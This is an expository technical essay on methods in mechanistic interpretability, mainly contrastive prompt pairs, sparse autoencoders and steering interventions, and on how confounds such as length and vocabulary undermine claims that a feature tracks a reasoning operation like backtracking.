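# Contrastive Prompt Pairs and the Attribution of Reasoning Processes to Features in Language Models

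## Activations, features and the claim to be tested

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how such a network produces its output by studying the numbers it computes along the way. One common method uses a contrastive pair, which is two inputs, or two matched sets of inputs, that researchers intend to differ in only one property. They run the model on both, look for internal quantities that differ, and attribute those quantities to the property.

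Here the property is a reasoning operation, meaning a specific step such as looking up an intermediate fact, checking a result, or backtracking (abandoning a step and redoing it). One text calls for the operation and its partner does not. If some internal quantity is high on the first and low on the second, one might conclude that it corresponds to the model's backtracking or checking. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as widespread but ambiguous, because text that contains reasoning also differs from other text in vocabulary and style.

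### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the transformer as the standard design for large language models. The transformers discussed here run from left to right, so the computation at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. At the last token, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

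Between input and output lies a stack of layers, 96 of them in the 2020 model GPT-3. At each token position the model carries one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token (together with information about its position). Each layer then makes two additions. The attention part reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions and brings information from them to the current one. The second part, a small feed-forward network known as an MLP, works on the current position alone. In the notation of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), lightly adapted, the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ passes through layer $l$ like this:

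$$h_i' = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{Attn}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = h_i' + \text{MLP}(h_i')$$

Apart from some rescaling steps, each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view and points out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The vector at the token "Wait" may therefore still encode the token's identity twenty layers later.

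An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer holds at one token position. In DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a fairly small model that researchers often use for this work, an activation has 4,096 entries, so a text of 1,500 tokens produces about six million numbers at a single layer.

### Directions instead of neurons

Trying to interpret those numbers one at a time, by asking what makes each one large, often fails. Early work tried this with neurons, the individual units inside a layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The residual stream adds another difficulty. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads or writes it to match,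 without changing the model's behaviour. The architecture therefore gives no single entry of the vector a meaning of its own.

Many researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which some property is thought to vary. A direction can combine all 4,096 entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few properties are present at once.

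This rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) break the hypothesis into two parts, that the model combines concepts by adding their vectors and that the length of a concept's vector gives its intensity. They also separate a weak version (some concepts work this way) from a strong one (all do), and they regard the strong version as false for at least some models. The methods in this field need only the weak version, but it must hold for the operation under study. If a model handled backtracking in some way that no single direction captures, a search for directions would still return whatever linear property happened to accompany backtracking.

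The quickest way to get a direction is to average the activations on each side of a contrast and subtract one average from the other. A more ambitious way is to first learn a large set of directions without using any contrast, then find which of them activate differently on the two sides of the contrast.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for learning that stock is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a separate, two-layer network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations while the language model itself stays frozen. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, its encoder computes a much longer vector $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, and its decoder uses that vector to rebuild the activation:

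$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$s and $b$s are numbers that training sets. The function $\sigma$ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If $d_i$ stands for column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder equation becomes

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

so the SAE rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary. A feature is one entry of that dictionary together with its weight $f_i(x)$, which measures how strongly it is active. (Some authors call the entries "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents.) Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), whose paper *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* searches for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, use a dictionary of 65,536 directions for activations of 4,096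 entries. They train it to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version, so it grows when the sum of directions leaves out part of the activation. This term alone doesn't determine which features are active, because with sixteen times more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector. The second term, the sparsity term, settles the choice by penalizing each active feature in proportion to its weight. The description with the lowest penalty usually has few active features. Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, training could reduce the penalty simply by making all the weights tiny and all the directions long. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the reconstruction error must fall to offset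 each added unit of activity.

In the simplified case where the directions have unit length and are at right angles to each other, the best weight for direction $i$ is $p_i - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative, where $p_i$ is the activation's component along that direction. The penalty therefore removes weak components and makes the weights on strong ones too small. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) treats this shrinkage as a defect of the penalty. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes designs that avoid it, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest weights for each activation.

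The loss does not refer to meaning, so a feature starts out as a number in a list. Someone names it after reading the passages on which it is most active, or after changing its weight and watching the output. The name is a guess. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and Sharkey and colleagues add that which features appear depends on the text used to train the SAE.

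### Interventions

To find out whether the model depends on a direction or feature, a researcher has to change it during a run, not just observe it. There are three standard ways to do this. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign. Ablation removes a direction or feature from the activations. For an SAE feature, this means subtracting its contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$. Patching replaces an activation or feature value in one run with its value from another run, such as the run on the other prompt in the pair.

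To steer with an SAE feature, both Galichin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues set $v = d_i$ and express $\alpha$ as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on a reference set of texts. A strength of 2 therefore moves the model's activation along $d_i$ by twice that maximum. The result may be well outside the range of activations the later layers received in training, which could explain odd behavior in a steered model.

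### Reasoning models and their traces

A reasoning model is a language model trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to write a long intermediate text before it answers. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early reasoning models. Galichin and colleagues show a trace for a school exercise, converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, in which the model writes about 1,500 tokens before it settles on (3, π/2).

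Reasoning traces contain many words that people use when they think aloud, such as "wait", "maybe" and "but". Galichin and colleagues hypothesise that these words correspond to moments of reasoning inside the model, which would help researchers decide where in a trace to look. But the model also reads each word it writes, as input for the tokens that follow. The activation at the position of "Wait" is therefore computed with "Wait" already in the input. The computation that led the model to write the word took place one position earlier.

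### The inference in five claims

Suppose that in a trace a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 398. It goes on, "Wait, 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68", and arrives at 408. One SAE feature is active on the token "Wait". Researchers compare traces like this one with traces that get to 408 at the first attempt, find the feature near the top of their ranking, and label it "backtracking". The case is invented, though the label is of a familiar kind, and it rests on five claims:

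1. The two sides of the pair differ in the operation and in nothing else that matters.
2. The feature reliably differs between them.
3. It follows the operation and not something that accompanies it.
4. Changing it changes the model's work as the operation predicts.
5. The operation so named is what the model performs.

Claim 1 is about the texts, so one can check it before running any model. It is false in the example, because the trace that backtracks also contains the word "Wait", a wrong product, a second calculation and more tokens. The feature could be responding to any of these. Each is a confound, a property other than the intended one that differs between the two sides. A better partner would contain the wrong product and the word "Wait", have the same length, and continue from 398 without backtracking.

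Claim 2 requires the feature to be more active on the backtracking side across many different problems, by a margin distinguishable from its ordinary variation, so a single "Wait" is not evidence for it. This requirement is roughly what Ma and colleagues call reasoning specificity, the first of their three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Claim 2 is the easiest of the five claims to establish, and a feature that only detects the word "Wait" would satisfy it if the word appeared only on the backtracking side.

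Such a detector should fail on Claim 3. Ma and colleagues' other two criteria fall under this claim. The feature should stay inactive on text that uses the phrases of reasoning without any reasoning, and it should stay active when a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but changes the words. So the "Wait" feature should be inactive on "Wait for me at the corner" and active when the model writes "That product looks too small" and then recomputes. A feature could fail these tests because the embedding of "Wait" is one of the terms in the residual stream sum that the SAE has to reconstruct, and a dictionary with 65,536 entries has room for a direction that represents little else. A feature that responds to something other than a word, such as arithmetic errors or a hesitant tone, would also be active wherever this model backtracks.

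Testing claim 4 requires making a prediction and then intervening on the feature. If the feature carries backtracking, ablating it should make the model more likely to keep 398 and use it in the answer, and steering with it after a wrong step should make the model return to the multiplication. If steering only adds more "Wait"s to the trace, the prediction has failed. But steering might only make the word "Wait" more likely, and the model might then revise because revisions usually follow that word in its training text. The behaviour would match the prediction even though the feature directly affected only the wording, so success on claim 4 does not make up for a failure on claim 3.

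The feature's name could be wrong even if the first four claims hold. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does in the computation). "Backtracking" suggests that the model registers 398 as wrong, drops it and returns to an earlier point. But the feature might instead mark low confidence in the latest number, whatever happens next, or make a fresh calculation more likely whether or not the first one was sound. Ablating the feature should reduce corrections on all three accounts, so that result cannot distinguish between them. Hu and colleagues advise stating the hypothesised operation, then working out where and when its effects should appear and what should stay unaffected. If the feature marks low confidence, it should also be active on uncertain numbers that the trace never revisits. If it prompts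 fresh calculations, steering with it should trigger one as readily after a correct 408 as after an incorrect 398.

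## Building contrastive pairs for a reasoning operation

Claim 1 is that the two sides of a pair differ in the operation and in nothing else that matters. Which differences matter depends on how researchers compare the sides. Suppose they subtract one average activation from the other, and suppose that each property of a text adds its own vector to the activation, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. Let $v$ be the operation's vector and $o$ the strength with which the operation is present, and let $u_k$ and $c_k$ be the vector and strength of some other property $k$. With a plus sign for the side that calls for the operation, a minus sign for its partner and bars for averages,

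$$\bar h^+ - \bar h^- = (\bar o^+ - \bar o^-)\,v + \sum_k (\bar c_k^+ - \bar c_k^-)\,u_k$$

A property that varies at random from pair to pair has about the same average on both sides, so it cancels out. If a property differs in the same direction in most pairs, it remains, and collecting more pairs of the same kind won't remove it. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, vocabulary overlap, answer format and task framing as common unintended differences.

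Researchers choose texts that call for the operation, but $o$ depends on whether the model performs it. If the model takes a shortcut on the text meant to require the operation, or performs the operation on both texts, the first term shrinks towards zero and the difference consists mostly of confounds.

### Five designs

The strictest design is the edited minimal pair, where someone writes one text and changes as little of it as possible to make the second. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, had a language model list subjects and put each into a fixed template, which gave 100 pairs per concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". A reasoning operation seldom depends on one word, so the edit usually has to change the information in the text. For example, "Ann has 3 bags of 4 apples. Her total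 number of apples is" requires multiplication, while "Ann has 3 bags and 12 apples. Her total number of apples is" does not. The topic, the answer and the last six words stay the same. But the second text contains the answer, so the activation of a feature for copying numbers would also differ between the texts.

An instruction contrast pairs the same question with different instructions, such as "Is 221 a prime number? Reason step by step" and "Is 221 a prime number? Answer directly". This holds topic, difficulty and correct answer fixed. However, the wording of the instruction differs, and so does the model's response, which might be two hundred tokens for the first prompt and one for the second. A feature that differs at the end of the prompt could therefore represent the expectation of a long answer rather than the reasoning operation. The model may also test some divisors internally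 before answering directly, in which case the operation is present for both prompts.

Task contrasts use entirely different questions. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", which needs reasoning, and "What is the capital city of the USA?", which needs recall. Benchmarks supply thousands of such questions, so this design takes little effort. But it holds nothing fixed except that both texts are questions, and researchers have to hope that the other differences average out. Differences in subject matter won't average out if the reasoning questions are mostly mathematics.

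Researchers can also take both sides of a pair from the model's own reasoning traces. They label some sentences as instances of the operation and compare them with the rest, for example "Let me check this by dividing 408 by 24" against "Now I add the two products". Both sides share the same problem, model and general style. However, a check has to follow the work it checks, so sentences labelled as checks tend to come later in the trace, and they often open with the same few words. Studies of backtracking often use such labels.

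In the last design, researchers sort the texts by the model's own reports. Suppose the model answers "Which river runs through Vienna?" and gives a confidence of 95 percent, then answers "Which river runs through Omsk?" and gives 40 percent. The first answer goes on the high-confidence side and the second on the low-confidence side. The form of the question stays fixed, and nobody has to label the texts. The two sides still differ in difficulty, how often the answers are right and how well known the cities are. If researchers take the activation after the report, the sides also differ in the number that appears in the text.

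| Confound | How it enters a pair | A possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Mathematics problems run longer than trivia questions, and reasoned answers run longer than direct ones | Match the distribution of token counts |
| Vocabulary | Numbers, "because" or "wait" occur mostly on one side | Put the same words on both sides, then test how well word counts alone predict the side |
| Topic | Reasoning questions come from physics, recall questions from history | Draw both sides from one subject |
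| Answer format | One side ends in a number, the other in a name | Ask for the same kind of answer |
| Difficulty | The question with more steps leaves the model less certain | Match the probability the model gives to the right answer |
| Position in the text | Checks and corrections come late in a trace | Compare moments at a similar depth |

Each of these remedies can introduce a new difference between the prompts. Padding a short question to match a long one adds words that the long one lacks, and a recall question as hard as a reasoning question will probably be about something obscure.

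### The Dallas prompts

Completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" seems to take two lookups, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. "The capital of Texas is" needs only the second. Both prompts are about American geography, lead to "Austin", and end in "is", so this pair is already better than most task contrasts.

The pair still differs in several ways besides the extra lookup. The Dallas prompt has eight words and the Texas prompt has five, so the final "is" falls at a different position. "Dallas", "state" and "containing" appear only in the Dallas prompt, and "Texas" appears only in the Texas prompt. The Dallas prompt also nests one phrase inside another. It is probably harder, so the model may give "Austin" a lower probability. The Texas prompt is a stock phrase that may occur word for word in the training text, so the model may complete it as a memorized string.

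Control prompts can take these differences away a few at a time:

| Control prompt | What it shares with the Dallas prompt | What still differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of the state named Texas is" | Length in words, position of "is", "state", the nested phrase, the answer | "Dallas" and "containing" |
| "Leaving out Dallas, the capital of Texas is" | Length in words, the name Dallas, the answer | Word order, and "Texas" is in the text |
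| "The mayor of the city called Dallas is" | Length in words, the nested phrase, the name Dallas | The fact requested and the kind of answer |
| "The state containing Dallas is" | "Containing Dallas" and the lookup of Texas | Length, the answer, and there is no second lookup |
| "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" | Everything except the names | The city, the state and the answer |

A feature for looking up which state a city is in should be active on the Dallas and Oakland prompts and on "The state containing Dallas is", and inactive on the other three. A feature for chaining two lookups should be active on the Dallas and Oakland prompts only. A feature for the name Dallas can be distinguished from both because it should be inactive on the Oakland prompt. To control for difficulty, researchers could extend the set to many states and compare only two-lookup and one-lookup prompts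 that the model answers with similar probability. Crossing the differences in a factorial design would separate them further.

These controls leave some problems unsolved. They assume that the model performs an operation only when the text requires it, but a model need not work that way. On "Leaving out Dallas, the capital of Texas is", for example, the model may retrieve Texas from Dallas just because it has read the name. A lookup feature that is active there would appear to fail the control, even though it is correctly responding to a lookup.

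The more serious problem is a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Texts about Texas often mention the two cities together, so the model could have learned to produce "Austin" after "capital" and "Dallas" with a single lookup, without representing Texas at all. Using cities that seldom appear in print with their state capital would make this less likely. An invented geography would rule it out: "Orvane lies in the province of Tesk. The capital of Tesk is Mirel. The capital of the province containing Orvane is". But the model would then find both facts in the prompt instead of in its memory, which is arguably a different operation, and the prompt would be three times as long. Finding out whether the model uses the memorised link for Dallas itself requires an intervention, such as swapping the features for Texas with those for another state, rather than a change of wording.

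Even a perfect pair of this kind could yield no difference in activations. If the model does go through Texas, it represents Texas in both prompts, so the subtraction cancels the intermediate fact. Any remaining difference would have to mark the lookup itself. But the model's weights carry out a lookup by changing one activation into another, and this need not leave a vector indicating that the lookup took place.

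### Where to take the activation

The token at which activations are compared determines which confounds affect the difference. At "Dallas" and "Texas" the current tokens differ, so their embeddings enter the subtraction directly. At "is" the current token is the same and the model has processed the whole prompt, but the lookup may already be over. When the model reaches "Dallas", it has already processed "the capital of the state containing", so it could retrieve Texas there, and attention could then carry only the result to "is". Measuring at both positions and comparing the results is safer than relying on either one.

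Hong and colleagues use the last token of the question, just before the model starts its answer. Zeng and colleagues also use the last token of their text prompts, but in their template that token is the contrasting word, so their difference includes the embedding of "happy" minus the embedding of "sad". This is harmless when the aim is to make a model write more cheerfully, but it would be a serious flaw in evidence for a reasoning operation.

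Another option is to average over all the tokens in a prompt, as Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) do in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, so that every word contributes a little regardless of its position. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, object that averages over contrastive sets absorb unrelated concepts and are dominated by a few tokens. They specify a concept with one prompt and two completions, such as "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud" after the same half-sentence about a view from a window. They score each completion by its log-probability per token, so that longer completions aren't penalised, and use the contrast to decide which example texts to weight most heavily when building the steering map.

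Contrastive reasoning traces can also share a beginning. For example, a trace up to "17 × 24 is 398" can be continued once with backtracking and once without. The texts and activations are identical up to "398", so the pair can show what differs once the backtracking is under way, but not what caused it. To show the cause, the texts have to differ before the continuations begin, for instance in whether the product is correct.

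### Language models as writers and labellers

Writing hundreds or thousands of pairs takes people a long time, so researchers often have another language model do it. That model may consistently make the "reasoning" version of a text longer or more hesitant than the "non-reasoning" version, even when instructed to keep the two alike. Zeng and colleagues checked all of their edited image pairs by hand and had to redo fewer than 5 percent. A similar check on reasoning pairs would be harder, because whether a text calls for an operation is less obvious than whether a face is happy.

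The labelling model has access only to the text, not to what happened inside the model under study. It will miss a check that isn't written out, and it may label a sentence as a check because it begins with "Let me double-check", even if no check follows. The labels then build the vocabulary confound into the contrast, and the feature that best predicts them may detect the phrase rather than the checking.

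### A direction between reasoning and recall

Hong and colleagues contrasted reasoning tasks with recall tasks on a large scale. The reasoning set included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its multilingual version, MGSM. The recall set included PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things, and the humanities part of the Chinese exam set C-Eval. They split another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, between the two sets by having GPT-4o score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning) and putting questions above 0.5 in the reasoning set. For each layer, they subtracted the average last-token activation of the recall questions from that of the reasoning questions.

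In all eight models tested (four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions), reasoning questions mostly pointed along the resulting direction and recall questions mostly pointed against it. This separation was clearest in the middle layers. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary. On MMLU-Pro, a question's position along the direction correlated with GPT-4o's reasoning score at 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. These two measures are not fully independent, because the same scores were used to sort the MMLU-Pro questions into the reasoning and recall sets.

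They also steered the models with the direction, adding it on reasoning benchmarks and subtracting it on recall benchmarks, at strengths tuned on separate validation questions. Gemma2-9B's score rose from 29.2 to 44.7 percent on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 61.9 to 63.5 percent on GSM8K. Gains on PopQA were between 0.8 and 2.2 points, and Mistral-7B stayed at 12.0 percent on MGSM. In a smaller test, they took 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's score. Steering them to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. But accuracy could only rise from 0, and any intervention that changed the answers would have corrected some of them.

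Does the direction follow reasoning, or just the look of a mathematics problem? Hong and colleagues argue for reasoning, since the same direction separates the two sides across question formats, subjects and languages. I don't think

 this settles it, because numbers and quantities run through mathematics, physics and chemistry alike, and through MGSM in every language. Their better evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 GSM8K problems as templates and changes the numbers and other details. When Hong and colleagues subtracted the direction, accuracy fell further on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The two sets share topic and vocabulary, so a direction that tracked only wording should affect them about equally. The explanation they offer is that the models had memorised some of GSM8K. It is also possible that the altered problems are a little harder and that any disturbance hurts harder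 problems more.

In a similar contrast, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured how well simple confounds separate reasoning questions from recall questions, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B. When the reasoning questions came from the mathematics set MATH-500 and the recall questions from PopQA, token count alone distinguished them with about 96.5 percent accuracy. Pairing questions of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, so Nabi drew on four datasets and matched the overall distribution of lengths. This gave 200 questions per side and reduced the accuracy of length alone to 65 percent. A classifier using only word frequencies still reached 96 percent, compared with 99.75 percent for the direction from averaged activations.

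The gap between 96 and 99.75 shows that the activations hold more than word counts, but the extra information could be word order or the typical phrasing of a mathematics problem rather than reasoning. The direction already separated the two sides almost perfectly in the earliest layers, where the residual stream still consists largely of embeddings, which suggests that it tracks wording. A fairer contrast would include recall questions about numbers ("How many protons does an iron atom have?") and reasoning questions without numbers ("Ann is taller than Raj and Raj is taller than Tom. Who is shortest?").

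### Two attempts at cleaner contrasts

One remedy is to build the confounds into both sides on purpose. Wang and colleagues do this for word meanings, with a format modelled on a guessing game. To get a direction from "treasury" to "bank", they ask the model to guess a word from "money, finance, teller, account" and, on the other side, from "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues hold the subject area fixed, and the remaining clues carry the difference. GPT-4o writes 500 such pairs for each pair of words, and four filters then cut them to about 130:

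1. Fixed rules drop pairs that contain the answer, a near-synonym or an empty word like "thing", and pairs whose lists differ by more than two tokens in length.
2. GPT-4o checks each remaining pair again, for instance for whether the shared clues really fit both words.
3. A simple classifier tries to tell the two sides apart from the model's activations, and pairs that it can't separate well enough drop out.
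4. Near-duplicates go.

GPT-4o rated the effect of steering Llama-3.1-8B at 1.28 out of 2 for sentences that already suggested the target word, 0.66 for sentences that suggested the source word, and 0.18 for unrelated ones. A vector made from the two words' input embeddings, rescaled to the same length, scored only 0.43 on sentences that suggested the target word, so the steering direction contains more than the identity of the two words.

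The idea of shared clues also applies to reasoning. The two problems in a pair can have the same people, objects and numbers, with only one requiring the operation. The separability filter is poorly suited to reasoning because it keeps pairs that the model's activations distinguish for any reason. A pair with a leftover difference in wording passes more easily than one that differs only in the operation. If a reasoning operation changes the activations only slightly, the filter would discard the best pairs and keep the flawed ones. Wang and colleagues already found lower separability for abstract words such as "ambiguity" and "luck" than for concrete ones.

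Xenos and colleagues leave the texts alone and clean up the direction afterwards. Their method needs several classes of text, such as texts that express different emotions. It centres all activations on the average of the class averages and computes for each class $c$ a matrix $S_c$, which records how far that class spreads from the common centre in every direction. For a target class $t$ and a set $N$ of other classes, it forms

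$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N|}\sum_{c \in N} S_c$$

where $r$ sets how heavily the other classes count. For a direction $u$ of unit length, $u^\top A_t u$ is large if the target class spreads widely along $u$ and the others don't. The method keeps the few directions with the highest values and removes everything else from the target's displacement, which is its class average minus the common centre.

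To test this, Xenos and colleagues introduced a confound by skewing the examples for ten concepts so that about 90 percent came from one cluster of topics. Without the projection, the steering score fell by 46 percent and the vector was closely aligned with the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. With the projection, which used no topic labels, the score fell by 12 percent and the similarity was 0.07.

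It works because the other classes also vary in topic. A confound that occurs only on the target side gets no such penalty. Suppose there are just two classes, backtracking and everything else, and let $\delta$ be the displacement of the backtracking average from the midpoint between the two. The other class then has displacement $-\delta$. Since $S_c$ is the sum of a class's internal variation $\Sigma_c$ and its squared displacement $\delta\delta^\top$,

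$$A_t = \Sigma_t - r\,\Sigma_{\text{other}} + (1 - r)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The displacement $\delta$ affects the choice of directions only when $r \neq 1$, and it then enters as a whole, with the operation and the word "Wait" mixed together. If every backtracking passage contains "Wait" and no other passage does, neither the operation nor the word varies within a class, so the algebra cannot separate them. Researchers would still have to write a class of texts that contain "Wait" without backtracking.

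### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

Some researchers don't start with contrastive pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, argue that contrasts work for happy and sad texts, but that reasoning behaviours overlap and are hard to label at scale. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) adds that manually inspecting traces is subjective and may miss subtle patterns.

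Zhang and colleagues split the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 into steps at line breaks. They recorded the activation at each break and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on these activations, using 500 mathematics problems and no labels. Then they asked GPT-5 to label every step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and found which features were most active on each kind. The directions for reflection and backtracking clustered in compact but overlapping regions of the dictionary. Other directions clustered by response length, so a dictionary learned without contrastive pairs can contain the same confounds as the pairs.

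To steer the model, they averaged the features specific to reflection into one vector and applied it at the final layer, at the last token of each step. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the number of reflection steps ranged from 58.6 to 166.9 depending on steering strength, compared with 90.5 without steering. The final layer's output is converted almost directly into probabilities for the next token, which here is the first word of the next step. The intervention therefore acts very directly on whether that word is "Wait", and the model may reflect because it has produced that word.

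They found another behaviour, confidence, without labelling any steps. They searched for the combination of SAE directions that makes the model's next-token probabilities most concentrated, then steered with the directions that contributed most. Reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8, and steps began less often with "Wait" and more often with numbers. This method relied on the researchers' judgement in choosing what to optimise. Concentrated probabilities are one possible meaning of "confidence", and a vector that favours number tokens at the final layer could also produce them.

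Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) learn features for whole steps in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*. Their encoder reads the earlier steps and the current one and produces a sparse vector. The decoder then writes out the current step from this vector and the earlier steps. Since the decoder already has the context, the vector needs to hold only what the step adds. This is a neat way to keep the topic of the problem, which every step shares, out of the vector.

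The training goal still rewards capturing a step's wording, because the decoder has to reproduce the step word for word. On GSM8K, a small classifier using the Llama-based features could predict a step's length with an error of about 2 tokens, compared with 28 for guessing the average length. It predicted whether the step was correct with 80.6 percent accuracy, compared with 70.5 percent for always giving the more common answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it, but the encoder that produced these features had already read the finished step. They also trained the encoder further for this purpose, on solutions that often came from other sources, so its features describe the text of a step better than they describe the computation of the model that wrote it.

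This analysis still depends on labels in several places. Gemini-3-Pro gave each feature a name of three to six words based on the text patterns associated with it. Symbolic checks determined which GSM8K steps counted as correct, and GPT-4o-mini judged the steps for harder problems. People chose the categories and wrote the definitions that the labelling models applied. When Zhang and colleagues compare a feature's activity on reflection steps with its activity on other steps, they are again contrasting labelled moments with the rest of the trace, which differs in vocabulary and position. But the labels did not influence which directions the SAE learned, so researchers can try several labellings on the same dictionary and see whether they pick out the same features.

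## From a contrast to a ranked feature

Claim 2 is that the feature reliably differs between the two sides of the contrast. Checking it requires a measure of the difference. For a direction, the usual measure is the difference in means, written $\bar h^+ - \bar h^-$ above. In full, with $h_j^+$ for the activation of text $j$ on the side that calls for the operation and $h_k^-$ for that of text $k$ on the other side, it is

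$$v = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{j=1}^{n^+} h_j^+ \;-\; \frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{k=1}^{n^-} h_k^-$$

This takes no training and gives one direction per layer. The position of a new text along it is $h \cdot v / \|v\|$. However, the formula does not account for how much activations vary within each side. Suppose the sides differ by 2 in one entry of the vector, which varies by 10 within each side, and by 1 in a second entry, which varies by 0.5. Then $v$ points mostly along the first entry, although the second separates the texts much better.

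An SAE has thousands of candidate features, so researchers have to rank them. Most scores correct for scale, because ranking by the raw difference in average activation would favour features with large activations everywhere.

### Three scores and a word detector

Ma and colleagues reduce each text to one number per feature, the highest activation the feature reaches at any token. Their main score is Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between the two averages of these numbers by their typical spread within a side:

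$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^+ - \bar a_i^-}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n^+-1)(s_i^+)^2 + (n^--1)(s_i^-)^2}{n^+ + n^- - 2}}$$

Here $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the standard deviations on the two sides. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

They repeat the ranking with two other scores. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen reasoning text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen text from the other side. It is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. Ties usually count as half, which matters for SAE features because their activations are often exactly zero. The activation frequency ratio is the share of reasoning texts in which the feature exceeds a small threshold, divided by the same share for the other texts, with 0.01 added to both shares so the denominator is never zero.

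Consider a feature that is active at 6 whenever the word "wait" occurs and is otherwise zero. Suppose "wait" occurs in 80 percent of the reasoning texts and 5 percent of the others. The averages are 4.8 and 0.3, and the standard deviations are 2.4 and about 1.31. With equally many texts on each side, the pooled spread is about 1.93, so

$$d = \frac{4.8 - 0.3}{1.93} \approx 2.3$$

This is almost three times the conventional threshold for a large effect, even though the feature only detects a word. The value 6 cancels out, so the effect size depends only on the two percentages. The table compares this feature with two other invented features that are also either off or active at a fixed value.

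| Feature | Active in reasoning texts | Active in other texts | Cohen's $d$ | AUC | Frequency ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects the word "wait" | 80% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.88 | 13.5 |
| Detects numbers | 95% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.78 | 2.3 |
| Tracks backtracking perfectly | 40% | 0% | 1.2 | 0.70 | 41 |

The perfect backtracking feature ranks last on Cohen's $d$ and the AUC because many reasoning texts contain no backtracking. Both scores are higher for features that are active in most reasoning texts, so features for common words outrank a feature for an occasional operation. The frequency ratio ranks the backtracking feature first, but it would do the same for a feature for a rare word that happened never to occur in the contrasting texts.

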